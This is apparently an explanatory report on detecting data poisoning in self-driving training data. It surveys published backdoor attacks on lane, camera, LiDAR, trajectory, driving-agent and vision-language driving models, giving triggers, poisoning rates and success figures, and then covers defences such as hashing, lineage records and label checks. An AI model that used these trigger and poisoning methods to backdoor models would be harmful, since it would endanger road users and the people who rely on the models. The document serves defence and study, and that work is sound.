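# Detecting data poisoning in automotive training data with anomaly detection and fairness metrics

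## How driving datasets are made and what poisoning means

Cars that brake for pedestrians, keep to a lane or drive themselves depend on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. For a driving model, the examples are recordings of roads, most of them labelled with what they show. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of these examples to make the model fail in a way the attacker wants. A carmaker can look for poisoning after training, by testing the finished model, or before training, by screening the dataset. According to Hershkovitz (2026) in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, screening generally costs little, is fast and catches crude attacks, but is less effective against samples designed to look valid. The same screening can also show which road users appear too rarely for the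 model to learn to recognise them.

### From the car to the training set

Suppose a test car approaches a zebra crossing at dusk, where two adults are walking across and a man in a wheelchair is waiting at the kerb. The car's cameras take images, which are detailed but get worse in low light. Its LiDAR, a laser scanner, times the return of light pulses to produce a point cloud, a set of 3D points. Its radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Software then works out trajectories, the positions of the car and the people around it over time. Text annotations describe the scene ("dusk, wet road, wheelchair user waiting") and are used to train models that combine vision with language.

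*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a typical process for making a training set. The process begins with a specification of how many distinct objects the data must contain and which countries, weather, light and road types it must cover. The specification follows from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which the driving function has to work.

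Anyone at the roadside can alter the data during recording by altering the scene. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes another attacker, who changes data on its way from the sensor to the archive. Recordings from customers' cars also have to reach the company's servers. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), in which EU member states coordinate on cybersecurity, names cloud and back-end systems as typical routes of attack on connected cars, largely because these systems are public-facing.

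Much of any drive is uneventful, so engineers keep only part of it. In the Qualcomm pipeline, software picks scenes by their metadata, location on a street map, and embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input internally. Images and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an engineer can type "pedestrian at a crossing" and retrieve matching scenes, including ones at dusk. An insider at this stage could keep dusk crossings out of the dataset without altering any images, by changing the metadata so that those scenes never match the search. *Robust Vision Systems* counts deleting data as poisoning, along with injecting and altering it.

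A large model running offline, the autolabeller, then labels the data by drawing boxes around people and marking lanes, signs and traffic lights. Its mistakes are unpredictable and human review is slow, as Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge, so other models check its output before or alongside human annotators. Hershkovitz lists annotation pipelines among the places that insiders and attackers with few resources could plausibly reach. Attackers can also target the autolabeller itself. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who publish a compromised pretrained model so that anything others build on it inherits the fault. An autolabeller built on such a model could leave wheelchair users unlabelled across a whole archive without any annotator being dishonest.

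Engineers then enlarge the dataset through augmentation, which adds changed copies of existing samples. They rotate, rescale or brighten the samples, or have a generative model produce variants. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano (2026) accept that augmentation makes a poisoning attack less likely to succeed. But in their experiments on public point-cloud datasets, the poison survived augmentation, spread through the augmented data and disturbed the classifiers' decisions.

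Training data also comes from simulators and public datasets. Simulators such as CARLA supply scenes that would be dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a child running out from behind a van. Whoever supplies the simulator or its digital figures could tamper with them. Public datasets come from outside the company, so the people who compile, host or copy them could also tamper with the data. Engineers set some of the data aside for testing. If the test portion comes from the same tampered source, it may contain the same wrong labels, and a model that has learned them will score well.

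Training continues after the car goes on sale, in what Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. Engineers collect the cases that the deployed model got wrong, relabel them, retrain the model and send it out again. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a hypothetical attack in which an outsider exploits this loop without access to any computer. The attacker puts up a sign shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". Passing cars stop, to be safe, and report an anomaly. A human operator correctly judges that this is not a traffic sign and teaches the model not to stop for it. The attacker repeats the trick with several vehicles to reinforce the training. After the next update, a sticker that turns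 the T of a real stop sign into an H may send cars straight through the junction. Dede and colleagues think that careful validation of the incoming anomalies could easily catch the attack, but that finding it inside the trained model could be hard.

### What counts as poisoning

A poisoned sample is a training example that someone has altered or added on purpose to change what the model learns. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* states the attacker's problem formally. Starting from a dataset $D$, the attacker produces

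$$D' = D \cup \Delta, \qquad |\Delta| \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ holds the injected, altered or mislabelled samples and $\epsilon$ caps their number. The attacker chooses $\Delta$ to make the trained model's loss, a measure of its error, as large as possible, either in general or on a chosen subset of inputs. (Strictly, a union can only add, so the deletions that the survey also lists need a slightly different formula.) There is one further condition, and it is the awkward one for screening: $D'$ must stay statistically close enough to $D$ to get past validation checks. When the attacker designs the poison with knowledge of the particular defence it will face, the result is an adaptive attack.

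The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. If someone alters 500 of 100,000 crossing images, the rate is 0.5%.

Suppose that in those 500 images the attacker adds a small yellow square to each pedestrian's jacket and deletes the box that marks the person. The model may then learn a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. It finds pedestrians as well as ever until somebody with a yellow square on their jacket steps onto the crossing. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For a model that sorts images into classes, Abbasi and colleagues define it as the probability that a test image, once it carries the trigger, gets the answer the attacker wants. Measured on $n$ test images, that is

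$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{\, i : f(x_i^{*}) = a \,\}}{n},$$

where $x_i^{*}$ is the $i$-th image with the trigger added, $f$ is the model, $a$ is the attacker's answer and $\#$ counts the images for which the two agree. For a pedestrian detector it becomes the fraction of triggered images with the intended failure. Ninety missed pedestrians out of a hundred wearing the square would make it 90%.

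These 500 images are dirty-label poisons because their labels wrongly omit a person who is in the picture. A clean-label poison has a correct label, so checking labels won't reveal it. A simple version would add the yellow square only to pictures of empty crossings. The label "no pedestrian" would be correct for each picture, but the model may still learn that a yellow square means an empty road. More refined versions change the pixels so that the image's embedding shifts to where the attacker wants it while its label remains plausible.

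A subpopulation attack worsens the model's performance on one group or condition, leaves the rest nearly unchanged, and needs no trigger. If wheelchair users are 1% of the pedestrians in a test set, and poisoning raises the detector's miss rate for them from 10% to 50%, the overall miss rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which an engineer could easily attribute to chance.

Authors use the word "poisoning" differently. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) sometimes reserve it for attacks that degrade a model generally, and treat backdoors separately. They argue that a generally degraded model is unlikely to reach production because its poor performance would be noticed, and that backdoors are more dangerous because accuracy stays high until the trigger appears. This seems right for these two kinds of attack, but subpopulation attacks fall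 between them because they are always active and average accuracy still hides them.

### Poison, error, rarity and absence

Much of the difficulty of screening comes from the fact that an attack can resemble three ordinary features of driving data.

| In the dataset | At the crossing | Origin | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sample | The man in the wheelchair has no box, because someone wants the model to miss him | Intent | Remove it and investigate its source |
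| Honest labelling error | He has no box, because a tired annotator overlooked him in the dusk | Accident | Correct the label |
| Rare legitimate scene | He is crossing backwards in heavy snow, correctly labelled | The world | Keep it |
| Under-representation | Only a dozen of 100,000 images show a wheelchair user | Choices in collection | Collect more |

The first two cases can be identical files. The image and label don't show why the box is missing, so any evidence has to come from outside the sample, from who handled the file and whether the omission recurs. One missing box looks like noise, but three hundred missing boxes from one contractor, all on people with a yellow square, suggest poisoning. The rare scene poses the opposite problem, because it looks strange but is valuable for that reason. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that it is hard even to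 establish which samples count as poisoned and which are legitimate but unusual.

Under-representation is different because no individual sample is at fault. A program that examines images one by one could pass all 100,000 without detecting that wheelchair users are almost missing. To find the gap, someone has to count how often such cases appear and compare the counts with the operational design domain. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset with no night-time scenes for a function that will have to work at night.

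### How to tell whether a detector is any good

Most automatic screening gives each sample an anomaly score, a number that measures how far the sample is from what is normal in the dataset. Some methods define normal using a trusted reference set, a small dataset whose origin and labels people have checked closely. The engineer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every sample that scores above it.

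Of the 100,000 crossing images in the earlier example, 500 are poisoned. If a detector flags 1,400 images and 400 of those are poisoned, its recall, the share of poisoned samples that it flags, is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, is 400 out of 1,400, or about 29%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean samples that it flags, is 1,000 out of 99,500, or about 1%.

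Even with a false positive rate of only 1%, more than two thirds of the flagged images are clean, because clean images vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Precision falls further as poisoned images become rarer. With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, and the same recall and false positive rate, precision drops to about 4%, and a reviewer would look at roughly 25 clean images for every poisoned one.

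All three figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned sample above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors but easy to overinterpret. At an AUROC of 0.95, on average 5% of the clean images, nearly 5,000 here, still score above a given poisoned image.

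### Why fairness belongs in the same screening

The clean images that a detector flags are unlikely to be a random selection. Unusual samples score high, and road users who appear in only a dozen of 100,000 images are unusual. Hershkovitz notes that attackers can shape poisons into small clusters that resemble a legitimate minority, and that aggressive filtering can remove rare but valid samples. A team that removes flagged images without counting which road users they show may therefore make the model worse at handling a rare group, which is also the aim of a subpopulation attack.

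Two measures show this. The removal-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of their samples that a filter discards. If a filter discards 1% of the images of adults on foot and 20% of the images of wheelchair users, the gap is 19 percentage points. The miss-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people that a detector fails to find. Measuring it requires a working detector, so a team that hasn't trained its model yet has to borrow an earlier one or train a trial one. Counting how many people from each group are in the data doesn't require a model.

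A more basic reason to combine poisoning detection with fairness checks is that both inspect the data before the final model exists and try to find out whom that model will fail. Dede and colleagues divide threats to AI into intentional ones, such as poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as unfair decisions caused by biases passing from data to model. They observe that the same technical challenges underlie both kinds. A pedestrian faces the same risk whether images of people like him are missing because someone maliciously removed them or because the collection schedule avoided his part of town.

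### Has it ever happened?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the poisoning of a production driving dataset. Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no such incident in 2024, from the media or from earlier research, and a few searches of news, the web and research preprints on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case either. In an April 2026 memorandum, Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of the four cases it features comes from driving. They concern a Microsoft chatbot; Wikipedia and the image collection LAION; a Russian-linked propaganda network; and a research demonstration on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The recorded incidents involving connected cars are hacks of the vehicles themselves.

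There is some evidence of real attacks outside driving. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that poisoning occurs, though security incidents specific to machine learning were less common than conventional ones. Carmakers' exposure is unknown. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which surveyed 271 practitioners, notes that nobody knows what fraction of companies let outsiders access their training data.

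The lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety. A company that found poisoned data in its archive would have little reason to announce it, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no crash to investigate. Without such reports, any figure for how often driving data is attacked would be a guess, so the case for screening has to rest on what researchers have shown to be possible, and that evidence is uneven. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) lists attacks at training time among the subjects that need more study. Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade demonstrations on four levels, from an attack on a task unrelated to vehicles (level one) to a reported vulnerability in a car on the road (level four). Of the six entries in their selection of poisoning and backdoor attacks, five stop at level two, a relevant task with no vehicle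 involved. The sixth, a backdoor in lane detection, reached level three on a small testbed vehicle.

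## Which poisoning attacks on driving models have been demonstrated

A team can only screen for attacks it has thought of, so it has to start from the published demonstrations. These cover most kinds of data that a driving model learns from, though nearly all use public datasets and research models. Their success rates are hard to compare because studies define success differently. It can mean that the model fails to detect a car, shrinks a bounding box, shifts a lane line by the intended distance or gives an answer that is too long.

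### Lane detection

A lane detector takes a camera image and returns the lines that bound each lane as lists of points. Research on poisoning these detectors goes back to *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han et al., 2022). *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao et al., 2025) introduces a less conspicuous attack and re-runs the 2022 attack as a baseline, so the two can be compared under the same conditions.

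In these experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data by changing both the image and its label. For the newer attack, an image generator added a small patch of brown mud or a traffic cone to the road. The altered labels omitted all lanes, shifted them sideways by 60 pixels or rotated them by 9 degrees.

With the mud trigger, the average success rate was 67% to 76% on CULane, a dataset of busy city streets, and 81% to 95% on TuSimple, a dataset of highways, depending on which of four lane detectors was the target. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 3 percentage points in the worst of the eight combinations of detector and dataset, and by less than 2 in the others. The 2022 attack had success rates of 63% to 69% on CULane and 60% to 93% on TuSimple, and it lowered one detector's accuracy on clean CULane images from 79% to 71%.

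Liao and colleagues also took 100 photographs of real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and the lane-shifting attack worked on 57% of them. When they prompted a general-purpose vision-language model to look for anomalies in poisoned images, it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. These low rates aren't very surprising, since cones and mud are common on roads. The labels are a better place to look for poisoning. If a tenth of CULane's training set were poisoned, the labelled lanes in about 8,800 images would be absent or would not follow the painted ones.

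### Objects in camera images

The standard attack on camera object detection is BadDet (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022). It comes in four variants. The trigger, a patch in the image, makes the detector report an object that isn't there, misclassify the object next to the patch, misclassify every object in the image, or miss an object altogether. The yellow square on a pedestrian's jacket in the previous section is an example of the last variant. All four need false labels. (BadDet patches also serve as test material for anomaly detectors, which a later section covers.)

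BadDet works poorly against models that combine camera and LiDAR. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues tested it on three such models in *BadFusion* (2024), with 15% of the training frames poisoned. They used KITTI, a public dataset of German street recordings that most of the LiDAR attacks below also use. BadDet's success rates were 39%, 7% and 6%. It also ruined the first model's ordinary performance. Mean average precision, a standard score for how completely and correctly a detector finds objects, fell from 94% to 36%, a drop no team would overlook.

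The failure comes from how these models fuse camera and LiDAR data. They use camera features mainly at the points where a LiDAR return lands, so they discard most of a small patch, and the part that remains differs from frame to frame.

*BadFusion*, by Chaturvedi and colleagues, proposes an attack that uses a small, single-coloured square on the vehicle, which survives this step. They changed the camera image and the box but not the LiDAR scan. At the same 15% rate, the attack's success rate was between 91% and 95%. Precision on clean data fell by 5 points for one model and rose slightly for the other two. All tests used recorded data. To make cars disappear from the model's detections, they moved the boxes away from the cars instead of deleting them, because deletion trained the model poorly. A search for missing boxes alone would therefore not find those samples.

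### Objects in LiDAR scans

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on LiDAR object detection. The attacker wants a car to be invisible to the self-driving vehicle behind it, for example to stage a rear-end collision for the insurance money. The trigger is a bulky everyday object on the car's roof, such as an exercise ball or a cargo bag. In the poisoned scans, cars carrying the object have no bounding box.

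When 14% of the training scans were poisoned, the detector missed 92% of the cars carrying a ball with a 40 cm radius. Its recall on clean scans, the share of real vehicles it finds, fell by 7 percentage points. The attack succeeded less often against two other detectors, at rates of 83% and 63%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a car without a box is easy to spot, so their second version attaches the trigger to fake vehicles instead of real cars. The fakes are clusters of points that blend into the scenery for a human viewer but have an embedding close to that of a real car. This version succeeded 75% of the time. To test how noticeable the fakes are, the researchers showed 50 scans containing 213 of them to 50 people recruited online, and only 13.5% of the observations picked out a fake. But the participants were asked to find vehicles, not signs of tampering, so a reviewer looking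 for odd clusters might do better. Checking the labels wouldn't help much, because there is no real car at that spot and the missing box is arguably correct.

They then mounted a LiDAR on a real car and approached a black sedan from 30 metres to 5. With the cargo bag on the sedan's roof, the detector missed the sedan in 96% of 187 scans for the basic version and 94% for the disguised one. With the ball, the figures were 97% and 89% of 130 scans. This is strong evidence that a trigger learned from edited files can work as a physical object, although they tested only one target car and measured detection, not braking.

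In *MOBA* (2026), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues replaced the exercise ball on the roof, which is conspicuous, with a flat, highly reflective plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in the rear window. They changed scans and bounding boxes in KITTI and tested the trained models on about 500 real recordings of a car with the plate. The average success rate was 93% for three LiDAR detectors and 96% for a fusion model, while precision on clean data stayed at about 90%. The extended version, *MOBA* (2025), reports a poisoning rate of 15%.

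These headline figures are for an attack that shrinks the box around the car, and *MOBA* defines success there as the proportion by which box sizes decrease, not the share of attempts that work. When the aim was to make the car disappear, success was 95% on one LiDAR detector but 58% on the fusion model. Similar-looking paper signs without the reflective surface reached only about 50%. When poisoning data for the fusion model, the attackers edited the LiDAR scan but not the matching photograph, so the plate appears in the scan but not in the photograph.

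### A LiDAR attack with correct labels

A label check could find evidence of nearly all of these attacks. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) avoids this by leaving the labels correct, as earlier clean-label attacks with physical triggers did for camera-based lane detection and traffic-light recognition. It adds a compact cluster of LiDAR points to cars in 16 of 3,260 KITTI frames, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The detector is meant to learn the cluster as a feature of cars, so that it classifies a pedestrian or cyclist who carries the cluster as a car.

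That happened for 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists, or 73% on average. The trigger disrupted 99% of the original detections when people missing from the output are also counted.

The control experiment makes this result less impressive. Parsons and Li repeated everything with a cluster of the same size made of randomly placed points. This cluster made the model classify 42% of the people as cars and broke every detection. Both clusters start as a ball of one metre radius and contain 1,000 points when inserted, enough to cover a pedestrian. Some of the damage may therefore come from the extra points themselves and have little to do with training. The main comparison is between two poisoned models, so it shows that the optimised shape adds 31 percentage points but does not isolate the effect of the poisoning.

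The effect on ordinary accuracy has a similar problem. Precision on clean data fell by 6.1 points to 57.5%, and by 7.7 points in the control. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this to the extra round of training both models received. They may be right, but the control was poisoned too, so a model given the same extra training on clean data would be a better test.

The attack also transferred poorly to a second detector. That test used a poisoning rate of 10% and looser criteria for success, but the optimised cluster still made the detector mistake fewer people for cars than the random one did (48% against 57%), although its false detections had higher confidence scores. Each result comes from a single training run with simulated points added to recorded scans. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether anyone could build the object and use it on a street.

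### Movements, driving logs and written answers

In driving models that learn from how vehicles move, the trigger can be a manoeuvre. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli demonstrated this in 2024 for trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where surrounding road users will go. According to *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the poisoned data contains trajectories that act as triggers, and the model mispredicts the future path when the attacker's car drives in that way. Because the trigger is in the trajectories, inspecting camera images would miss the attack.

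Chen and colleagues attack a driving agent, a model that outputs steering and throttle directly. The agent learns from logs that record, moment by moment, the surroundings, the action taken and a reward for how good that action was. In one example, the victim car suddenly turns left when two cars overtake it at the same time, one on each side. To train the agent to do this, the attacker adds logs of this double overtaking, replaces the recorded action with the dangerous left turn and changes the reward.

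At first the backdoor was too sensitive, and a single overtaking car could set it off. The researchers fixed this by adding near-copies of the trigger in which the victim drives normally. This makes the backdoor harder for a defender to find by chance in testing, but it also leaves the dataset with an unusual number of similar manoeuvres, some followed by normal driving and some by a swerve. Chen and colleagues report that the attack was effective on five agents with six combinations of trigger and action, all in a driving simulator. The agents received a numerical summary of their surroundings, not raw sensor data.

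Vision-language driving models, which answer questions about a scene, can also be attacked through the text they learn from. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such models answer more slowly. They used DriveLM, a public dataset of driving scenes with questions and answers. In 10% of the training images, they overlaid a faint reflection, such as a bicycle or a bus, on the front camera view. They also put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer, either the start of a funny story or a fake notice about updating the model.

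The success rate varied with the reflected object and the passage, from 0% to 46% on the smaller of two models and from 13% to 43% on the larger. The larger model's overall answer score barely changed between triggers, but the smaller model's ranged from 27 to 54 out of 100, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the poison leaves normal performance intact. In one case the reflection lengthened the average answer from 177 words to 229, though waiting for even 177 words before acting would be a problem for a car. Liu and colleagues tested only recorded data and did not try any defences. Other researchers have since proposed graffiti as a trigger for this class of model.

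### Does augmentation clean the data?

Augmentation might remove poison, because a generative model tends to reproduce the most common features of its training data, and those are normally harmless. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues tested this for 3D point clouds in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, the augmentation study mentioned in the previous section.

Lazrag and colleagues found that poison survives augmentation in an experiment on two classes of object from the public dataset ModelNet. They altered the shapes of training samples in one class, left the labels correct, and raised the poisoning rate in steps from 0% to 40%. The attack was meant to degrade performance generally, not to plant a backdoor. They then trained one classifier on the original data and another on data augmented by a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learns to produce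 new samples resembling the old ones. The two training sets were the same size, so size could not explain a difference in results, and the test objects were clean.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to driving. Each ModelNet sample is the shape of a single object, whereas a road scan is sparse, contains many objects and shows only the side of each that faces the sensor. The 40% poisoning rate is also far higher than in any of the attacks on driving data. At that rate, the altered shapes are common enough that a generator would learn to copy them.

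Simple forms of augmentation may weaken a poison, but a team shouldn't count on them to filter it out. The fusion models in *BadFusion* were trained on resized, rotated, shifted and flipped data, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that augmentation made one of their detectors harder to attack, but the success rate on that detector was still 63%.

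### How realistic are these attacks?

Most of the high success rates depend on poisoning 10% or more of the data. Several of the studies varied the rate. With their clean-label cluster, Parsons and Li tried nine rates from 0.1% to 15%, and success levelled off once 5% to 10% of the data was poisoned, with a peak of 83%. In *BadFusion*, going from 15% to 20% lowered the success rate from 95% to 92% with the usual trigger but raised it from 62% to 84% with a larger one. The table gives results from three others:

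| Attack | Lowest rate tried | A middle rate | Highest rate tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof object, LiDAR detector (Zhang and colleagues) | over 50% success at 2% poisoned | over 70% at 6% | 92% at 14% |
| Reflective sign, LiDAR detector (*MOBA*) | 70% at 5% | 90% at 10% | 94% at 15% |
| Reflective sign, fusion model (*MOBA*) | 65% at 5% | 69% at 10% | 96% at 15% |
| Bicycle reflection, vision-language model (Liu and colleagues) | 3% at 5% | 43% at 10% | 71% at 20% |

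(The last row deserves some caution. Liu and colleagues list identical figures for both of their text passages at every rate except 10%, which looks like a single set of runs entered twice.)

Poisoning 15% of KITTI's usual training set of 3,712 frames means altering about 560 frames. In a company archive of a million frames, it would mean altering 150,000 inputs and usually their labels too. We don't know whether an attacker would need that many. The share and the number of poisoned samples rose together in each study, so we can't tell from the results which of the two matters.

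Parsons and Li consider it unrealistic for an attacker to edit labels, because companies that annotate their own data control the process closely and outside annotations go through review. Chen and colleagues disagree, pointing out that outside annotation is routine: the driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the labelling company Scale AI, and BDD100K used the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

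Both are partly right, but access to labels alone isn't enough for most of these attacks. A contractor who returns only labels can delete bounding boxes but can't paint mud into a photograph or add points to a scan. Someone who hosts or redistributes a public dataset can change both the labels and the sensor data. Someone at the roadside can place an object in the scene but can't change the labels, so only clean-label attacks are possible. The 0.5% result matters despite its weaknesses because, if it also holds with a physical object and on other detectors, an attacker would need much less access than in the other LiDAR attacks.

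Some of the poisoned models would also raise suspicion in ordinary testing. A team with an earlier, clean model for comparison could notice a loss of six or seven points in recall or precision. A team training on a new dataset for the first time has no such baseline and might attribute the loss to harder data.

The physical tests described here measured a model's output on real scenes. No poisoned model steered a full-size car in these tests. The closest to a driving test is still the lane-detection backdoor on a small testbed vehicle, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues placed at level three.

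### What each attack leaves in the data

For screening, the attacks differ mainly in where they leave an inconsistency in the data. Most dirty-label attacks create a mismatch between a label and the scene. Attacks that edit a single sensor's file create a mismatch between sensors, but there is no such mismatch if the attacker puts a real object in front of the recording car, because camera and LiDAR both register it. Clean-label attacks leave only the repeated trigger, which may resemble something harmless. For instance, Parsons and Li note that a filter for very strong LiDAR reflections would also flag ordinary traffic signs.

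The checks in the table follow from how the attacks work. The attack studies themselves tested few of them.

| Attack | Trace left in the data | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane attacks (Han and colleagues; Liao and colleagues) | Lane labels missing or out of line with the paint, in frames that share a cone or mud patch | Compare labels with an independent lane detector; look for what the mismatched frames have in common |
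| BadDet | The same patch in many images; boxes near it missing, invented or of the wrong class | Compare labels with a second object detector; search for repeated patches |
| Camera trigger against fusion models (*BadFusion*) | Boxes too small for the car or displaced from it; a plain square on the vehicle | Compare each box with the LiDAR points of the car |
| Roof object, basic version (Zhang and colleagues) | Cars without boxes, all with a bulky object on the roof | Compare labels with a second detector or the camera image |
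| Roof object on fake vehicles (Zhang and colleagues) | Clusters that look like scenery but have car-like embeddings; nothing matching in the camera image | Search for car-like embeddings outside boxes; compare LiDAR with camera |
| Reflective sign (*MOBA*) | A patch of strong returns on the rear window; box shrunk or missing; no plate in the photograph | Compare box with points; check reflection strength; compare LiDAR with camera |
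| Clean-label cluster (Parsons and Li) | A dense, compact cluster on a few correctly labelled cars | Search for unusual point density; compare LiDAR with camera if only the scan was edited |
| Trajectory prediction (Pourkeshavarz and colleagues) | A recurring, unusual manoeuvre by a neighbouring car | Group similar trajectories and inspect their sources |
| Driving logs (Chen and colleagues) | Dangerous actions with rewards that don't fit; many near-copies of one manoeuvre with different outcomes | Recalculate rewards from the scene; compare actions across similar situations |
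| Reflections and long answers (Liu and colleagues) | Off-topic text repeated at the start of answers; a faint overlay in one camera view | Search answers for unusual length and repeated phrases |

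## Checking sources, labels and agreement between sensors

A team can look for many traces of poisoning without first modelling what normal driving data looks like. It can check whether files have changed since recording, compare labels with a detector's output, and test whether the camera, the LiDAR and the annotation describe the same physical object. These checks come first because they take the least work. They also find accidental errors, which are worth fixing but make poisoned data harder to identify.

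### Hashes, signatures and lineage

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. If the test car hashes its image of the dusk crossing, anyone can recompute the hash a year later to check whether the file has changed. Someone able to alter the file might also replace the stored hash, so the car signs the hash with a secret key, and others verify the signature with a matching public key. A lineage record lists which car recorded the file, who or what labelled it, and who changed it afterwards.

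Together these checks prove only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, not that it was clean when signed. If an attacker walks over the crossing with a yellow square on his jacket, the car will sign a genuine photograph of the trigger. A dishonest annotator can also sign a label file with a missing box. Lineage records help afterwards, because a team that finds one bad file can pull everything else from the same source.

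In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, turned these tools into a procedure. Their joint guidance recommends signing the original data and having whoever changes it later sign the revision (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). An append-only ledger records every change. The team enters any augmented copy it keeps, such as a cropped or flipped image, as a new item. Before each training run, the team checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, it aborts the training and audits the whole database.

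CISA's notice announcing the guidance, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, addresses it to the defence industry, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, not to carmakers in particular. Machine-learning teams may fall well short of it in practice. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) cites earlier studies in which teams adopted data versioning and lineage tracking unevenly and often treated data as transient. The automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800 lists integrity and traceability among the properties of a safe dataset, but Abbaspour and colleagues, who build their framework on the standard, leave protection against unauthorised changes to future research.

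### Poisoning a dataset through the web

Some datasets list a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how to exploit the delay between the list's publication and the download. The maintainer looks at an image and publishes its address. Later the domain expires, and an attacker buys it and puts a different image at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's image. This is called split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different data.

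An attacker can poison a web-scraped image dataset cheaply by buying domains that host its images. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. These shares are far below the 10% or more used in most of the driving attacks, but Carlini and colleagues point to earlier attacks on uncurated web data that needed only 0.01%. Because the attacker can't change the captions, they have to find domains whose images already have captions that suit the attack.

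Frontrunning poisoning needs only a few minutes of control. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but the site publishes snapshots of its contents on a known schedule, and the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit a page just before the program reaches it, so that editors correct the page too late for that snapshot. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

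Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer publishes one for every image and users discard any image that doesn't match its hash. But the match also breaks when a website makes a harmless change, such as resizing or re-encoding an image. Hashes don't stop frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when someone hashes it. Carlini and colleagues propose visiting pages in random order, or holding edits back long enough for moderators to review them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners concede that this depends on curators recognising a malicious edit, and that subtle edits can look valid to a human reviewer.

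Driving datasets such as KITTI come as archives of files, so expired domains mostly don't affect them directly. The risk is indirect, because carmakers use general-purpose models trained on web images to search, label and check their own recordings. For instance, the automatic annotation check that Abbaspour and colleagues describe uses OpenCLIP, a family of image-text models, many of which were trained on LAION's collections.

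### Searching for wrong labels

An engineer can find wrong labels by comparing them with a model's predictions, unless the model memorised those labels in training. The usual remedy is out-of-fold prediction. The engineer splits the dataset into five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth, then repeats this for each part, so that every sample's prediction comes from a model that wasn't trained on its label.

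Confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, turns such predictions into a list of suspects. For each class $j$ it computes a threshold

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x),$$

where $X_j$ holds the samples labelled $j$ and $\hat p(j \mid x)$ is the model's out-of-fold probability that $x$ belongs to class $j$. The threshold is thus the model's average confidence in that class. If a sample has a different label but its probability for class $j$ reaches $t_j$, it counts as a probable $j$. Suppose images labelled "cyclist" get an average cyclist probability of 0.8. An image labelled "pedestrian" with a cyclist probability of 0.85 then goes on the list. Counting these cases for every pair of classes also gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse them.

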